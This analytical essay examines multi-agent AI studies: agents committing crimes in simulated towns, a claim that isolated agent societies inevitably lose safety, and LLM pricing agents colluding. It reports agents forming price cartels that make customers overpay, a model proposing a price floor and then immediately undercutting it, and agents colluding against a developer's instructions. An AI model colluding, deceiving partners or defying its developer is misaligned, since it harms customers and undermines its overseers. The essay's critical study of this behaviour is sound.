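An agent playing tit for tat would also have retaliated against Flora. An agent imitating profitable theft might have stolen from bystanders, but Kade did not. Kade could have had the same disposition in the all-Claude town, where nobody burned its home. At its mixed-town crime rate, it would have committed 1.3 crimes on average over its 1,826 actions there. It committed none, which is unsurprising because all three of its mixed-town crimes came from a single dispute.

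Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. The three Grok agents in the mixed town took 2,277 actions and committed 10 violations, compared with the roughly 105 they would have committed at the first rate. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours.

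The roles could also explain the drop in the mixed town. The 4.6 percent is an average over all ten roles, but Grok played only three of them in the mixed town, where Gemini played the Anchor role. In one study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, in which every agent ran on a newer Grok model and crime brought rewards, Anchor alone committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Leaving out that role would cut the total by a factor of ten, about as much as the drop in the mixed town.

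Akkil and colleagues also describe the same neighbours in two incompatible ways. They credit the Grok agents' improvement to a "low-violation majority", but write that the Claude agents kept up their research projects despite a "high-violation majority". By their own count, two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the mixed town's crimes, so the first description is more accurate, and most of Kade's neighbours did not set it a bad example.

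### What would show that company changes a disposition

Researchers would first have to run each town many times. Emergence AI reports running each one "several times" and seeing the same overall pattern, but it doesn't say how many times and publishes figures from only one run per town. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their Grok town three times under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from zero to 33. Their runs lasted only three simulated days, they changed several of the original rules, and they are promoting their own protocol. Even so, with a range that wide, a difference of three crimes is meaningless. The difference between zero crimes and 683 is harder to attribute to chance.

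They would also have to swap an agent's partners and keep everything else the same. Kade could play the same role among Claude agents in some runs and among Gemini or Grok agents in others. Adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town would show whether Kade was reacting to other models or just to arson. GovSim's researchers made a similar change when they added a greedy newcomer to a settled group.

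Finally, the researchers would need to measure the agent's disposition before and after, which they could do by giving it an anonymous chance to cheat a stranger before it moves in and another after fifteen days. If Kade had only been retaliating against Flora, it would treat the stranger as fairly as before. If it had absorbed new norms, it would cheat more often, at least until the researchers cleared its memory.

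Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models, but its report also calls safety "an ecosystem property". The report ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures, which are systems whose limits on agents are mathematically proven, but none of the towns tested one. The company chose most of its models for their low cost, so the results may not hold for the developers' strongest models.

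In September 2026 the company released a second experiment, with seven towns and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. 杨 reported in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their group. Those agents trusted each other too readily, which would not show up in a count of thefts and punches.

### Moltbook and the claim of inevitable decay

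One of the five towns had no recorded crime by the end. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *THE DEVIL BEHIND MOLTBOOK*, argue that such safety cannot last in a society of agents that keeps improving itself without outside input. Their February paper combines a mathematical argument with a small experiment and examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The argument rests on four premises:

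- There is an ideal distribution of outputs, nearly all of them safe. A model becomes less safe as its own outputs diverge from this ideal.
- The society is isolated, so no new information about the ideal enters after the start.
- In each round, the agents produce a limited number of outputs and retrain on those alone.
- If a certain kind of output, and everything similar to it, is missing from a round, retraining makes that kind rarer.

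If a particular safe response makes up one in 1,000 outputs and the agents retrain on 1,000 outputs per round, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that a round won't include it. Each time the response is missing, it becomes rarer and so more likely to be missing again. Rare safe responses therefore tend to vanish, and the model drifts from the ideal.

But only rare responses are at risk of disappearing through this process, because a refusal that agents give half the time will appear in practically every round. Rare unsafe responses should disappear in the same way, which could make the society safer. Under this measure of safety, any loss of variety also counts as a loss of safety. If the agents came to answer every dangerous request with one identical refusal, they would move away from the ideal without harming anyone.

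Wang and colleagues also use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to show that an isolated society cannot gain information about the ideal. That information could still stay constant, so the theorem does not prove decay. Their formal conclusion is that isolated societies "typically" degrade once parts of the safe range have become rare enough. This is weaker than the paper's title, which uses "always", and its abstract, which calls lasting safety in such a society "impossible".

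Moltbook is a poor test of the argument because it does not clearly meet its premises. Wang and colleagues do not show that the agents were retrained on one another's posts, and one of their examples begins with a post urging AIs to go on strike, written by what they call a user. Their other examples include an invented religion called Crustafarianism, a proposed language of 256 symbols, and a thread on destroying human civilisation, to which some agents added details. The thread is worrying if the agents meant it. But the religion looks like role-play, and in an example labelled a collusion attack, agents who saw a leaked password-like key warned others not to use it and advised its owner to replace it.

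These are a handful of threads chosen because they were strange. To show decay, the paper would need to measure how common unsafe posts were in the site's first weeks and again later, and it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues put agents running on Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of self-improvement. In one version the agents set each other questions and retrained on the results, and in the other they stored lessons in memory. In both versions, the agents became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. With retraining, the average harmfulness of their answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

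That decline agrees with the earlier finding by Shao, Ren and colleagues that models became less safe when they trained on tasks they generated themselves. Such a decline may well be common under this kind of training. But a score of 3.6 means the model was easy to trick at the start, and 20 rounds with one small model cannot establish what must happen to every society. The experiment also had no comparison group that received outside correction, so it does not show that isolation caused the decline.

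Emergence World cannot settle the question either, because its agents could read live news and their models were never retrained. Most commercial agents will not meet the premises either. Wang and colleagues' first proposed remedy is an outside checker that removes unsafe outputs before the agents learn from them. A firm already supplies that kind of outside information when it audits its purchasing agent's trades and corrects any problems it finds.

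## Pricing agents that cooperate against customers

An audit is good at finding trades that lose a firm money, but it is less likely to catch an agent that overcharges the firm's customers. Suppose four suppliers sell a part that the purchasing agent needs, and each lets an AI agent set its price. The pricing agents face their own social dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the others, but all four earn less if they all do it. If they cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers overpay for as long as the cooperation lasts.

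Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market of this kind with four sellers, each of which pays 1 per unit supplied. When the sellers compete, they charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they all charge 2.05, the price a monopolist owning all four would set, they earn 0.20 each. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others' earnings fall to 0.08 each.

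If the others responded by competing forever, as players of Grim would, this cut would be profitable only when the chance of another round was below (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. For shops that expect to stay in business, the chance is well above that. At 2.05, their customers pay 54 percent more than at the competitive price of 1.33, and 24 percent of them buy nothing, up from 2 percent.

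Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Antitrust law is poorly suited to stopping this because a violation generally requires an agreement.

### Programs that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can arrive at tacit collusion by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. After every round, it adjusts the entry for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and the long-run profit it expects from the situation it now faces. It usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information, less often as time passes.

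In the main version, two sellers with equal costs each chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the prices from the round before. They could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Calvano and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result with a profit index:

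Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly, so the index is 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. The index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely colluded in markets with three sellers and almost never in larger ones, although some later experiments found more collusion.

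High prices may result from collusion, or from the programs' failure to learn that undercutting pays. To distinguish between the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the old level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

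After a program was forced to cut its price slightly, it usually lowered the price again in the next round, even though its rival had not yet reacted. This makes sense if the program had learned to expect retaliation, but not if prices were just drifting back to a stable level.

None of the programs learned Grim. Their random experiments kept disrupting the high prices during training, so they needed a way to return to cooperation, like the forgiving strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation was also strategic, since the index fell to 0.16, close to the competitive level, when the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits. Cooperation therefore grew during training and recovered after a defection, but only among programs that gave enough weight to future profits.

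### Slow learning and special conditions

With middling settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round. But Calvano and colleagues say that profits began to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them.

Training in advance only partly carries over to new partners. In tests that paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then rose quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at somewhat lower profits.

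Economists also disagree about whether such results are collusion. Lee cites studies in which high prices came from too little experimentation, and others in which the design of the learning program determined whether prices became competitive. Too little experimentation is a poor explanation for the results in Calvano and colleagues' main setting. In about half of the runs, each program had found its best reply to the other, and on average the programs fell short of their best possible profit by only 0.2 percent. The effect of program design is harder to dismiss because both sellers used the same kind of program, and a firm with a different design might get different results.

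The simulated market was also simpler than a real one. Unpredictable demand reduced the index to between 0.70 and 0.80. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random, which brought the index below 0.60, but prices still stayed well above the competitive level. The researchers tested these complications one at a time, but a real market may have all of them at once.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms seldom disclose how their software works. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with prices rising only when the programs could respond to each other, but it does not show what the programs had learned.

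### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without first being trained to do so, which removes most of the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and kept written notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the fact that its competitor was also a program.

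Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these wordings without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

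Judging by their notes, some agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is causal evidence, but the effect is small, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the high prices.

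Another test gives less clear evidence of strategy. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should strengthen the incentive to cut prices. Average prices barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents may have avoided low prices out of habit. But the instruction did not specify how much less a later profit was worth, so an agent that calculated carefully might also have barely changed its prices.

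In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. Its average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The published profits give an index of 0.43. The newer, more capable model colluded only partially, but it still priced above the competitive level.

### Price floors with and without a private channel

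Fish and colleagues' agents could communicate only through their prices. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested the effect of adding a private communication channel. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on explicit price floors.

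When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed price floor, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

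Investigators can find a written agreement on a price floor, but if agents only match each other's prices, the prices themselves are the only evidence. Blocking private messages could therefore remove the written evidence of collusion without lowering prices.

### Sellers that run on different models

Copies of one model may find it easy to settle on the same price because they tend to make the same choices. Lee tested whether a mixture of models would break up the collusion, using inexpensive models with little or no written reasoning. Four sellers played 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. These are some of the results for the last 50 rounds:

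| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in single-model markets. The market with one seller of each kind came close to competition, but its difference from the single-model markets was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

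The GPT result shows a limit of the profit index, which can fall below zero because of overpricing as well as fierce competition. These sellers charged an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and drove away so many customers that they hurt themselves as well. Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs, where prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

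The high prices also had a different basis from those of the Q-learning programs. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. They mostly held their price whatever the others did, which looks more like a fixed disposition than a strategy of punishing sellers who undercut.

Sellers that keep prices high can be exploited. In mixed markets, Gemini kept its prices up while its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. If firms copied the highest-earning seller, they would switch to DeepSeek, and markets made up only of DeepSeek sellers were much less collusive. Selection could therefore erode this kind of cooperation and benefit customers, though Lee did not simulate it.

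### Agreements that did not last

Agents that agree on a price may also undercut it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs simulations in which models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another. In its July 2026 test, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 a bottle for drinks the sellers were buying at $1.50. When the others agreed, it immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

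TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 went back on a truce 11 times over the whole test, while the GPT model did so twice and Kimi K3 once. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the model also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

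Distrust among sellers helps customers only if it leads to a price war. A one-cent cut in a markup of 65 cents saves customers almost nothing, and a seller that breaks one price-floor agreement may propose another the next week.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* puts Opus 4.8 at 4 of 12. With so few runs, the difference between the models could be chance. Andon Labs' testing has also put models under pressure. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes a prompt from one competitive test that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

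### Trust, obedience and benevolence

A group of pricing agents can keep every promise they make to one another, do exactly what their owners asked, and still harm everyone who buys from them. Trust among agents, obedience to users and benevolence towards everyone affected are separate properties, and an agent can have one without the others:

| Case | Did the agents keep faith with one another? | Did they follow their users' instructions? | Effect on outsiders |
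|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers that maintain a price floor | Yes | Yes, if told only to maximise profit | Customers overpay |
| GPT-5.6 Sol undercutting its own floor | No | Yes | Customers save a cent |
| Mythos 5 agents that let a contest decide the programming language | Yes | Two of the three did not | None known |

Trust can also lead agents to disobey their developer. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the research organisation METR documented OpenAI agents that gave up their own runs to help a group acting against the company's instructions.

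A model's obedience is hard to judge when a user's instructions leave out something the user cares about. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who does not want to collude and asks the model whether it would. When they asked GPT-4 this question, it answered no. Several merchants could each rely on that answer in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices.

An agent may also refuse to collude for reasons that have little to do with customers. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 turned down a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. If these were the models' real reasons, Opus 4.8 might collude once it believed nobody would punish it, while Sonnet 4.5 would be more likely to keep refusing. Running both models without the risk of punishment would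 test this.

Customers can lose even when sellers never coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which an online platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. An honest purchasing agent could overpay in such a market even if no seller broke a promise to it.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough to protect customers. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators can also test pricing software in a way they cannot test human managers. They can demand a firm's program, run it in a copy of the market and force a price cut to see whether its rivals retaliate.
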